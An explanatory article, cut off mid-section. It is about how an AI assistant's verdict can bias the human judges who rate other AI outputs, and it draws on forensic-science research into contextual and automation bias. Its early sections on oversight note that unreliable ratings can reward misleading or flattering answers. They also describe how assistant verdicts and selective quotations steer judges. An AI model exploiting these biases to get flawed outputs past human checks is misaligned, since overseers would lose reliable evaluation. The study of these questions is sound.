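# Contextual bias when AI assistants help humans judge other AI outputs

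## What is contextual bias, and how could an AI assistant cause it?

Contextual bias occurs when information about a case, other than the evidence being examined, distorts a person's judgement of that evidence. Forensic scientists have studied it for two decades, because fingerprint and DNA examiners often learn things about a suspect that are irrelevant to the fingerprint or the DNA. People who check the work of AI systems can be in a similar position when they see a second AI's opinion before forming their own.

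A chatbot might write, for example, that the Forth Bridge opened to trains in 1882. A paid rater must mark the sentence accurate or inaccurate, and may search the web before deciding. The rater's screen already shows that a second AI system has judged the sentence "Accurate" with 85% confidence. That verdict is wrong, because work on the bridge began in 1882 and it opened in 1890. A rater working alone would probably find the opening date within a minute or two. After seeing the verdict, the same rater may stop at the first page that mentions 1882, or may not search at all.

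The rater here is the judge (the person who gives the verdict on an AI output), and the second system is the assistant. The bridge sentence is an invented example of a real task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave that task to raters from an online recruitment platform in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, using sentences written by Gemini models.

### Why people judge AI outputs, and why they need help

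Developers use human verdicts to train, evaluate and monitor their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's outputs for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. Jain and colleagues point out that if the ratings are unreliable, training can reward answers that only look good, including misleading and flattering ones. An AI judge can do much of the rating, but developers still use human verdicts to train and check it.

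Biased verdicts can do more damage than careless ones because a majority vote is less likely to correct them. A vote among five judges removes most mistakes that they make independently. But if all five have seen an AI assistant wrongly label a sentence "Accurate", they are likely to make the same mistake, and the majority verdict would then be wrong too.

A long computer program or a survey of medical research is harder to check than the bridge sentence, and a judge without the right training may be unable to check it at all. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a resulting "dependency trap" in which people most want AI's help where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker judge evaluate a more capable AI system. The usual framing assumes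 that the judge is trustworthy but the system may not be. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest handling many items.

Several of these methods show the judge an AI's arguments. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. In open consultancy, a single AI chooses which answer to argue for, so the judge's only adviser is also the system whose answer is in doubt. In hybridisation, people and an AI rate separately, and a rule then combines the ratings, for example by accepting the AI's verdict wherever its confidence is high and sending the rest to people. The human ratings are no longer separate once people have an AI assistant for those remaining hard cases, which is the arrangement Jain and colleagues set out to study.

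### What an assistant can show

The assistant in that study split a sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and then rated the claims and the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out runs with a faulty format and took the most common rating as the verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that rating, so if 34 of 40 remaining runs rated the sentence "Accurate", the confidence was 85%. Because the output had separate parts, the researchers could show a judge some and hide others.

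Across different systems, an assistant's contribution can take any of these forms, alone or together:

| Form of assistance | What the judge of the bridge sentence might see |
| --- | --- |
| Search results | The assistant's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found |
| Quoted evidence | A passage copied word for word: "Work on the bridge began in 1882" |
| Summary | The content of several pages, retold in a few lines |
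| Critique | A written list of alleged faults, such as "confuses the start of work with the opening" |
| Reasoning | An explanation of how the evidence supports or contradicts each claim |
| Verdict | "Accurate" |
| Confidence score | "85%" |

An assistant steers the judge openly when it gives a verdict, but it can also steer with quoted evidence, because it chooses what to quote. The line about 1882, for example, is true and comes from a sound source, but it leaves out the only date that matters. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that a quotation was certain to be genuine but might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. How much judges rely on an assistant depends on which of these forms of help they see.

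### Contextual bias and its relatives

Official definitions of contextual bias differ in breadth. The OSAC Lexicon entry *bias, contextual*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a tendency for case-specific information to affect the impartial collection, perception or interpretation of evidence. *Cognitive Bias Effects Relevant to Forensic Science Examinations* (2020), from the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales, uses a looser wording, under which contextual bias occurs when someone has information besides that under consideration and it influences the outcome, consciously or not. The standard example is a laboratory scientist who knows that the suspect has confessed, and experiments have shown the effect in forensic examiners. Read literally, though, the looser wording would also count it as bias when a judge corrects a mistake after reading a sound critique, so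 the definition has to keep the word "distortion".

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a judge accepts "Accurate" without opening the pages that contradict it. In the strong form, the judge reads the 1890 date but still accepts "Accurate", assuming the machine knows better. Both are errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong cue. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no cue came. For example, an assistant's critique might list three faults in a long answer and miss a fourth, which the judge never looks for because the critique doesn't mention it.

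On this account, an error counts as bias only if the judge could have found contrary evidence. A judge who had no means of finding the 1890 date was mistaken but not biased. Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which could apply to paid raters with a quota.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand" (Nickerson, *Confirmation Bias*, 1998). After seeing "Accurate", the judge searches for "Forth Bridge 1882", gets a page headed "1882–1890" and takes it as confirmation. Judges can also start with a belief of their own. Recchia and colleagues suggest that they may assume a model is highly competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. The bias can also work against the assistant, since a judge who is sure that chatbots get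 dates wrong may dismiss an assistant that is right.

Anchoring is the tendency of later judgements to stay too close to a first value or verdict. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the classic account, describes how people estimate a number by starting from one they already have and adjusting it, usually by too little. Suppose the judge has to give a probability that the bridge sentence is true. If two good reference works both give 1890, that probability should fall close to zero, whatever the starting figure. But a judge who started from the assistant's 85% may stop at 30%.

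One word on a screen could trigger all of these biases at once. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe a common route in which an early AI suggestion acts as an anchor and people then look for evidence that confirms it. Contextual bias depends on the information coming from outside the evidence, automation bias on the source being a machine, anchoring on the suggestion coming first, and confirmation bias on what the judge then does with the evidence. A researcher could therefore distinguish them by changing one feature of the case. If the same "Accurate" sways the judge just as much when it comes from a colleague, the machine is not the cause. If the effect disappears when the verdict arrives after the judge has finished searching, the order was the cause.

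### Which information a judge needs

Judges need some context. The person judging the bridge sentence needs to see the user's question, at least to know which bridge it was about. Forensic scientists use the term "task-relevant information" for what an examiner needs to answer the question put to them. Under the current rule in England and Wales, set out in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Guidance* (2026), experts should have enough task-relevant information to choose and interpret their tests, and should see no task-irrelevant information, such as a suspect's previous convictions.

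The US National Commission on Forensic Science, in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, gives a test for distinguishing task-relevant from task-irrelevant information. Information is task-relevant if a competent analyst needs it to draw conclusions about the propositions in question, from the physical evidence at hand, by an accepted method. A fingerprint examiner may need to know that a print came from a curved surface, because curvature changes how a print looks. A confession fails the test because it makes the print more likely to be the suspect's for reasons unrelated to how the prints compare.

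The Commission also defined task-relevance formally. Let P be the proposition being assessed, NP its denial and E the evidence. The examiner must estimate how probable the evidence would be if P were true, p(E|P), and if P were false, p(E|NP). Information is task-relevant if it could help with either estimate.

In the bridge example, P is "the bridge opened in 1882" and E is a web page giving that year. Suppose the judge learns that the page copied its text from a chatbot. Such a page could easily give 1882 even if that year were wrong, so p(E|NP) goes up and the page loses most of its weight as evidence. The page's origin is therefore task-relevant. The assistant's verdict of "Accurate", given without explanation, doesn't help the judge with either estimate. It may still be a good reason to believe the sentence if the assistant is usually right, much as a confession is a good reason to suspect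 the person who made it. A fingerprint examiner should ignore such reasons, but it is much less obvious that a judge of AI outputs should.

Relevance also depends on the stage of the work. In the Commission's example, witness statements can help someone decide what to collect at a crime scene but are irrelevant to interpreting a laboratory test.

### How researchers measure the effect

Researchers can't tell what caused a wrong verdict from that verdict alone, so they compare groups of judges. They take items with known answers, have some judges rate them without the assistant and others with it, and then sort the items by whether the assistant was right. Jain and colleagues did this, as did *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Researchers can sort the items even when the judges never see the assistant's verdict, because the researchers know what it was.

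The following figures are invented. They describe 1,000 sentences, on 800 of which the assistant's verdict is right.

| Sentences | Number | Judged correctly without assistant | Judged correctly with assistant | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant right | 800 | 560 (70%) | 680 (85%) | +15 points |
| Assistant wrong | 200 | 120 (60%) | 70 (35%) | −25 points |
| All | 1,000 | 680 (68%) | 750 (75%) | +7 points |

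The middle row shows that the judges became much worse on the sentences where the assistant errs, which are the ones where an independent human check matters most. This decline is not visible in the bottom row, which on its own makes the assistant look like a success.

That 25-point loss is over-reliance, which means doing worse with an assistant than without it on the items where the assistant is wrong. Under-reliance means answering wrongly despite the assistant's help on items where the assistant is right, and here it affects 120 of the 800 sentences, or 15%. Under these definitions, which Jain and colleagues use, only over-reliance is measured against unaided judges. Under-reliance counts every remaining error, including those caused by carelessness.

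*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that some researchers instead define over-reliance as the rate at which people accept wrong advice. On the invented figures, that rate is 130 of 200, or 65%, compared with the 25-point difference from unaided judges. But unaided judges would have got 80 of the 200 wrong anyway, so the 25-point difference is the better guide to the harm the assistant does.

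The overall change is an average of the two rows, weighted by how often the assistant is right. If the assistant is right on a share r of items, the change in points is 15r − 25(1 − r). At r = 0.8 this is 12 − 5 = 7, at r = 0.5 it is −5, and it breaks even at r = 0.625. So an assistant that helps on a general sample could do harm on a set of difficult items, even if the judges treat it the same way. Hybridisation tends to produce such a set, since it sends people the items the AI is least confident about.

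The assistant alone is right 80% of the time, so judges who accepted its every verdict would be more accurate than the judges in the table, who are right 75% of the time. But they would catch none of the assistant's 200 errors, while the judges in the table catch 70. Recchia and colleagues argue that tests of oversight methods should include this kind of deference as a baseline.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measure. It sorts items by the assistant's final verdict, but an assistant can reach a wrong verdict while displaying good evidence. The measure also records an outcome without identifying its cause. If the only page on the screen gave a false date and the judge could find no other, the error would count as over-reliance, though it would not be automation bias by the definition of Jovchevski and colleagues.

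## What do experiments show about forensic examiners who know too much?

To test for contextual bias, forensic researchers keep the evidence the same and change only what the examiner knows about the case. For example, an examiner might call two fingerprints a match, then call the same prints a non-match after hearing that the suspect has an alibi. The alibi may have swayed the examiner, but examiners are sometimes inconsistent for no particular reason, so a good experiment includes a comparison group that re-examines the prints without the new information.

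### Where a fingerprint comparison leaves room for judgement

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the mark a finger left at a crime scene, with a known print from a suspect. The known print is usually clear, but the latent print is often smudged or incomplete. Examiners look at the overall flow of the ridges, the points where a ridge ends, splits in two or forms a dot, and sometimes finer detail such as pores. Under the FBI's procedure, the examiner should analyse the latent print first, then compare it with the known print and decide whether the same finger made both. A second examiner then verifies any identification.

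Much of fingerprint comparison depends on judgement. A blurred line may be a ridge that ends, or a continuous ridge that left an incomplete mark. A difference between two prints may mean that different fingers made them, or only that one finger slipped. The FBI's rules in 2004 set no minimum number of matching points. A single unexplained difference ruled out an identification, but the examiner decided what counted as an explanation. Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist who led several of the best-known experiments in this field, calls this latitude "forensic degrees of freedom" in *Biased and Biasing* (2025). He argues that the more latitude examiners have, the more opportunity there is for bias to affect their decisions.

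### The Mayfield misidentification

In March 2004 the Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators linked to the Madrid train bombings. A computer search of the FBI's fingerprint database listed Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as one possible source. Three FBI examiners concluded that the print was his, and a court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in detention. The FBI withdrew its conclusion after the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man named Daoud.

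The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* attributes the error partly to circular reasoning. The examiners used Mayfield's clear print to decide what the unclear latent print showed, then counted what they saw as evidence that the two matched. Investigators could demonstrate this because the first examiner had marked seven points on the latent print for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's prints. After seeing them, he changed his reading of five of the seven. He relabelled four points, for example from a splitting ridge to an ending one, and moved the fifth. Each change brought his reading of the latent print closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's prints later showed that the examiner's first reading had been right on four of the five.

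The examiner then charted 15 points that the latent print and Mayfield's print seemed to share. Ten corresponded to real features on Daoud's finger, which resembled Mayfield's to a degree that the investigators called extremely unusual. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger, and the latent print alone showed little or no evidence of them. The investigators concluded that the ten real similarities had led him to see false ones.

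The examiners gave less weight to differences than to similarities. When one part of the latent print didn't fit Mayfield's finger, they attributed it to a separate touch, although the ridges flowed consistently across the gap. They also picked out pores and ridge edges that seemed to match Mayfield's print and blamed distortion for the many that didn't. The first examiner told the investigators that he hadn't looked for usable detail of this kind until he had started the comparison.

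The FBI laboratory didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim when it made the identification, though accounts of the case often mention his religion. Its records gave his name and arrest record and showed that he had been fingerprinted at a military installation. By mid-April, when the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, the examiners had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The investigators thought that this knowledge probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider, but that the laboratory's faith in its own experts mattered more.

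The second opinions gave little protection. After the error, the FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts, who thought that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. One of the three FBI examiners admitted that his high regard for his colleagues had biased his review. The Inspector General's investigators didn't find enough evidence to say the same of the official verifier, who declined an interview. They pointed out that the court's expert had no FBI colleagues to please and still made the same mistake. But that expert also knew the FBI's answer, and he later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement" with it after he found eight points in common.

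Mayfield's own fingerprint misled the first examiner, so the case is a poor example of a prejudicial story distorting a first judgement. The examiner needed that print for the comparison, but it was not task-relevant when he was working out what the latent print showed. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners record the features they see in a latent print before they begin the comparison, and the FBI changed its procedure after the case.

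### Experiments that kept the evidence and changed the story

Dror, Charlton and Péron based an experiment on the Mayfield case in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, they found a pair of prints that that expert had judged a clear match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other experts who didn't know about the study confirmed that all five pairs matched.

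A colleague then showed each expert the old pair, saying that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested covertly sometime in the following year, so they took this for ordinary work. They could examine the prints for as long as they liked, and had instructions to ignore the background information and judge only the prints. One of the five again called the pair a match. Three now called it a definite non-match, and the remaining expert said there was too little information to tell.

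The result is striking, but the experiment had no comparison group, and some of the experts might have changed their minds after five years even without the story. Dror and colleagues argue that if they had tested ten times as many experts and all the new ones had kept their original judgments, roughly 10% would still have been susceptible. That argument assumes the story caused all four changes. The story was also much stronger than most of what an examiner hears in casework, since it included the "right" answer, a non-match.

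Dror and Charlton used more ordinary information in another 2006 experiment. They gave eight sets of prints to six experienced examiners, according to a presentation on the National Academies website. They led the examiners to believe that a suspect had confessed, which implied a match, or had a verified alibi, which implied a non-match. The examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. That is far below four in five, which is consistent with weaker information having a weaker effect. The examiners made 48 judgements in all, so they changed eight at most.

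Even DNA evidence can be hard to interpret when a sample mixes material from several people. Dror and Hampikian (2011) took such a mixture from a real gang rape case. One of the attackers had testified against another man in exchange for a lower sentence, and the original analysts concluded they could not exclude that man as a source of the DNA. The researchers gave the same material to 17 other analysts without telling them about the testimony. As Curley, Munro and colleagues report in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, 12 of the 17 excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original analysts.

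This shows that the DNA data allowed conclusions other than the original one. It is weaker evidence that the testimony caused the original conclusion, because the researchers didn't give the testimony to a second group of new analysts. Analysts disagree about difficult mixtures even when nobody has tried to bias them. In a US study called MIX13, 108 laboratories interpreted mixtures from five mock crimes, and their conclusions varied significantly. The original laboratory might have interpreted the mixture differently from most others even without the testimony.

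A more recent experiment had the controls that these lacked. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 online participants 36 short videos of a man walking down a corridor, in the style of security camera footage. After each video, participants read either that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had judged the upcoming photograph to be a match or not a match, or that no super-recogniser had seen the material. They then saw the photograph and decided whether it showed the man in the video.

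The researchers had made up the opinions, which were right exactly half the time. They rotated the videos and messages between groups of participants so that no particular face could account for the results. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of six, estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Super-recogniser's supposed opinion | Photograph showed the same man | Photograph showed a different man |
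| --- | --- | --- |
| "Match" | 5.01 | 4.53 |
| "No match" | 4.53 | 5.00 |
| None | 4.94 | 4.72 |

When the photograph showed the same man, a false "no match" opinion lowered accuracy to about 76%, from 82% with no opinion. When it showed a different man, a false "match" opinion also seemed to lower accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives clear evidence that a false opinion can make people miss a true match, but weaker evidence that it can make them identify the wrong man, which is the more serious error in a criminal case.

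A misleading opinion also made participants hesitate. When the photograph showed the same man, they took about 3.9 seconds to answer after a false "no match" and 2.8 seconds after a correct "match". They were also less confident after the false opinion. Some participants evidently noticed that the opinion conflicted with their memory but followed it anyway.

Across all the trials, the type of opinion had no significant effect on accuracy, because the gains from correct opinions offset the losses from false ones. Over-reliance on an AI assistant may not show up in overall accuracy for the same reason. The face experiment also resembles judging with an AI assistant more closely than the confession studies do, because participants received an opinion on the very question they had to answer from a supposedly expert source.

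### What a count of 29 studies can establish

The standard review of this research is *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (2019), by Cooper and Meterko of the Innocence Project, a US organisation that seeks to free wrongly convicted people. They found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Eleven studies concerned latent fingerprints, and each of the other 13 disciplines had between one and three. Seventeen studies analysed only practising examiners, two analysed only trainees, and three analysed examiners together with students. The other seven mostly tested students or members of the public.

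In nine studies, information about the suspect or the crime affected analysts' conclusions. Knowing a previous examiner's decision had an effect in four studies, and how analysts received samples for comparison had one in another four. For example, analysts know which answer the police expect if they receive only the suspect's sample, but not if they receive several samples.

Cooper and Meterko's review shows that bias extends beyond fingerprints and beyond one research group's materials. But a count of studies can't measure the size of the effect, and most disciplines have too few studies to be ranked by vulnerability. Cooper and Meterko also judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to provide useful evidence, so their summary that the 29 studies "demonstrate influence of confirmation bias" is too strong if readers take it to mean that every study reliably found the effect.

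### Ambiguous evidence and expertise

Context matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. In an earlier experiment by Dror and colleagues, university students compared pairs of fingerprints, some shown with emotional material about a crime. The material made the students more likely to report a match when the prints were unclear, but had very little effect on pairs that clearly matched or clearly didn't. One explanation is that people weigh what they see against what they expect, and rely more on expectation when the evidence is unclear. The Mayfield print fits this pattern, since an FBI unit chief later rated its quality at two or three out of ten.

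The face experiment tested the idea directly by showing half the participants low-resolution videos. In that group, participants averaged about 0.6 more correct answers out of six after a correct opinion than after a false one. In the group with clearer videos, the gap was under 0.4. This difference is in the expected direction but may be due to chance, because the interaction between video quality and the opinion shown was not statistically significant.

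If ambiguity matters this much, the average effect in any experiment depends on how many hard items the researchers include. A study of clear fingerprints could find no bias even if examiners are biased on hard ones.

It is less clear whether expertise protects examiners from bias. Dror argues that it doesn't, and that experience can even increase bias, because experts rely more on learned expectations and attend more selectively. These expectations work well in typical cases but may mislead experts in unusual ones. The five experts in the 2006 experiment were not immune. But *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) found that context influenced novices more than experts when they checked a conclusion that another examiner had supposedly reached. The novices made 46 errors, while the experts made four.

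Those error counts reflect both skill and bias, because novices would make more mistakes than experts even if nobody had told them anything about the case. Expertise could reduce the harm from bias simply because experts find fewer prints ambiguous. That advantage would shrink or disappear on prints that experts also find unclear. This explanation would reconcile the two sets of findings, though no experiment described here tested it.

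The face experiment can't settle whether skill protects people from bias. Its participants took a standard test of memory for faces, and the researchers concluded that better face recognition didn't reduce the influence of bias. But only one of the 195 participants scored highly enough to count as a super-recogniser. The test scores also didn't predict how accurate people were across the experiment, which suggests that the test didn't measure the skill the task required.

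Forensic examiners tend to think they are safe from contextual bias. Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror surveyed 403 of them. According to a summary by Curley, Munro and colleagues, examiners were most likely to see contextual bias in other forensic disciplines, less likely to see it in their own, and least likely to accept that it might affect their own judgements. They can't all be right that bias mainly affects other examiners. The survey measured beliefs, so it doesn't show that any particular examiner was biased, but it suggests that asking examiners is a poor way to find out whether irrelevant information swayed them.

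Deciding to ignore the information probably isn't enough either. The experts in the 2006 experiment had instructions to ignore it. Dror calls the belief that willpower can remove bias an "illusion of control", and warns that the effort may even strengthen the bias, because trying to suppress a thought can keep it in mind. He also reports that fingerprint examiners learn about a suspect's criminal history in over 40% of cases, so the problem arises in routine work.

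### How much survives the criticisms

Curley, Munro and colleagues give the fullest critique of this research. Many samples were small, most extremely in the 2006 study, which had five experts. Some researchers used statistical tests on numbers too low for the tests to be valid. Curley, Munro and colleagues add, drawing on Cooper and Meterko's review, that none of the researchers explained how they randomly assigned people to groups. Participants also differed in how much they knew about such experiments. Someone who guesses that the researchers are looking for bias may respond to that guess as well as to the story about the suspect.

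They also object that much of the research was done in artificial conditions. Participants may lack an examiner's usual tools and reporting scales, and may see equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, which is unlikely in real casework. These experiments may therefore show how well people perceive patterns, but not how accurate a working forensic laboratory is. The objection is fair for many studies, but not for the 2006 experiment, in which the experts believed they were doing their normal job. The complaint about student participants also applies to only some studies, since 22 of the 29 in the 2019 review analysed examiners or trainees.

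Several experiments found no bias, or found bias that did not reduce accuracy. Kerstholt and colleagues found no effect of context on examiners who compared shoe prints or, in another study, on examiners who judged whether a particular gun had fired a bullet. They then looked at real firearms cases that two examiners had assessed in turn. The second examiner was more likely to conclude that the gun had fired the bullets, although the researchers had expected the first, who knew more about the case, to be more biased.

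Searston, Tangen and Eva found that people declared more fingerprint matches when the crime was severe, but were no less accurate overall. In such a case, the context has lowered the threshold for declaring a match, so people find more of the true matches but also declare more false ones. Curley, Munro and colleagues conclude that contextual bias doesn't always lead to error, and suggest that context may sometimes improve accuracy. But even if overall accuracy stays the same, more of the errors are false matches, which in a criminal case means more evidence against innocent people.

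*The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) addressed some of these criticisms by testing fingerprint examiners and students on the same evidence. Participants received varying amounts of case information before comparing fingerprints and footwear impressions. Neither withholding all the case information nor removing only the irrelevant parts made a difference. The examiners were better than the students at recognising matching fingerprints and excluding non-matching ones, but no better at comparing footwear impressions.

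The footwear result means researchers can't treat "experts" as a single group, because training in one discipline may not carry over to another. The fingerprint result means students are a doubtful substitute for examiners. Withholding information showed no benefit, which is harder to interpret. Ordinary case details may have little influence on examiners, or these particular prints may have left too little doubt for the details to matter. Either way, the result counts against assuming that removing irrelevant information will always produce a measurable improvement.

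There is good evidence that context can change a person's verdict on ambiguous material. Researchers have found the effect in several disciplines, among working examiners as well as lay people, and in a controlled experiment with 195 participants. But its size is poorly established. The most dramatic result, an effect on four out of five experts, comes from a study with a very small sample, an unusually strong story and no comparison group, and some later studies with more ordinary information found no effect. These experiments do not yet show how many real forensic conclusions would have been different if the examiner had known less.

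## What happens when the suggestion comes from a machine?

Examiners hear about a confession or an alibi from other people, but many suggestions now come from software. Police forces use computers to pick out which of millions of stored fingerprints or faces are worth comparing, and radiologists use AI that marks suspicious areas on a scan. These systems suggest an answer to the same question their user has to decide, as an AI assistant does when it shows its verdict to someone judging another AI's output.

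### How a fingerprint search produces a list

To search an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) for a latent print, the software, an examiner or both first mark the print's ridge features. The system then scores each stored print for similarity to that pattern and lists the best candidates in order. According to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023), an examiner usually compares the latent print with the top 10 to 20 candidates by eye. If none of them matches, the examiner can mark the features differently and search again.

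The score measures only resemblance. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) cautions that developers have not designed these systems to determine whether two prints came from the same finger, or how strongly a resemblance supports that conclusion. A list can have a top candidate even if the person who left the print has never been fingerprinted. The larger the database, the more likely it is to contain a stranger's print that closely resembles the latent print, as Brandon Mayfield's did.

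The right print isn't always at the top either. AAAS describes a 2010 test by the US standards institute NIST in which the best system ranked the true match first for only 66.7% of 1,114 latent prints. A second test soon afterwards showed improvement, but an examiner who looks closely only at the first candidate will still miss some matches.

### What happened when researchers changed the order

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the order of candidates in an AFIS list affects fingerprint examiners. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, for 55,200 comparisons in all. The researchers varied where the matching print appeared in the list, which should have made no difference if examiners were judging only the prints.

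The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or wrongly called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even if the correct match was further down.

Examiners also spent more time on whichever print came first, according to Stewart and Kukucka's account of the experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. The errors near the top of the list suggest that the extra time didn't do enough to prevent false matches. The Mayfield examiners also studied a lookalike print closely and saw similarities that weren't there.

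This is stronger evidence than most of the confession and alibi experiments provide, because working examiners made thousands of comparisons in what they took to be ordinary cases. False identifications may still have been rare. Gibb and Riemen cite an FBI study in which examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs that came from different fingers and wrongly excluded 7.5% of those that came from the same finger. If casework is similar, the order of the list will more often cause an examiner to miss the right person than to name the wrong one.

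### Random scores beside three faces

Stewart and Kukucka ran their own experiment on facial recognition software, which searches a database of faces in much the same way. They recruited 156 US adults online and excluded seven who had guessed the study's purpose, leaving 149. Participants saw a security camera image of an armed robber next to three photographs that a program had supposedly picked out. The photographs carried "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had made up and assigned to the faces at random. All three photographs showed people who only resembled the robber, so any identification was an error.

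Participants rated how similar each face was to the robber's, from 1 to 7, then chose the robber or answered "none of them". In a second task, with a different robber and three new faces, each face came with a randomly assigned piece of biography instead of a score.

| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
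| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The last column covers only participants who picked someone, 110 in the score task and 84 in the biography task. The scores moved the similarity ratings by a full point, but the 110 identifications split almost evenly between the three faces. The biographies changed the ratings only slightly, and the overall difference just missed statistical significance, but about half of those who picked someone picked the man with the criminal record.

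Twenty-two people picked the man who could not have committed the robbery because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but not the dates. The attention check supports that suspicion. At the end, participants had to select the true statements from a list of six about the candidates, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone else but kept all 149.

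Inattention usually weakens an effect, so it probably doesn't explain why the ratings shifted. It could more plausibly explain why the identifications didn't shift, because people who had forgotten the scores couldn't use them when choosing.

The design has two other weaknesses. The face with the score of 98 always came first and the one with 84 always came last, so some of the effect on ratings may be due to order. Also, no group saw the faces without added information, so although 74% of participants in the score task wrongly identified someone, we don't know how many would have done so without the scores. Stewart and Kukucka conclude that automation bias impeded the search for the perpetrator. Their data show that it changed how similar the faces looked, but not that it caused any false identifications.

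The participants had no training in comparing faces, but this may be less of a limitation than it seems. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

### Why a changed impression need not change the verdict

A similarity rating can change by any amount, but an identification changes only if a different face gets the highest rating or a face crosses the level of resemblance the person requires to name anyone. Suppose a participant would rate the three faces 5, 3 and 2 without any scores. If the first face gets a score of 84 and the third gets 98, the ratings might become 4.5, 3 and 2.5. They have moved towards the scores, but the first face is still the obvious choice.

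That may not be the whole explanation, since a shift of a full point should change some close decisions. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because with only 110 identifications, the true share for the top-scoring face could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 43%.

What the information is about may also matter. A similarity score bears on how alike two faces are, while a criminal record bears on who might have committed a robbery, whatever the faces look like. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number. They also point out that the faces in the biography task were all Black and those in the score task were all White. Most participants were White, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race, so the biography task may have left more room for bias. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

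People's verdicts change when they see a machine's verdict. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) analysed answers from 343 of 376 volunteers, who each judged whether the faces in 12 pairs belonged to the same person. Some saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and others saw no label. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly called them a match 25% of the time with the label "same person", 19% with no label and 17% with the label "different people".

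Volunteers had a lower threshold for declaring a match when the label was "same person" than when it was "different people", much as people did for severe crimes in the fingerprint experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva. The labels made no clear difference to how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. People shown a score of 98 still have to decide how much similarity is enough, which may be why the scores affected identifications less than these labels did.

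Telling people to ignore such labels may not work. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which a fictitious algorithm labelled 20% of face pairs wrongly. Participants were less accurate on those pairs, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

Howard and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the suggestion comes from a machine. They told some volunteers that a computer had produced the labels and others that a person had. Switching the label from "different people" to "same person" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when the labels were attributed to a computer and 8.3 when they were attributed to a person. The effects were similar even though 18% of volunteers said they didn't trust other people to identify a face, compared with 8% who didn't trust computers. At least in this task,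 the apparent automation bias seems to be a more general tendency to go along with an earlier opinion.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical imaging offers a better test of expertise, because researchers can give trained doctors wrong suggestions and compare how doctors with different levels of experience respond. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of categories. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

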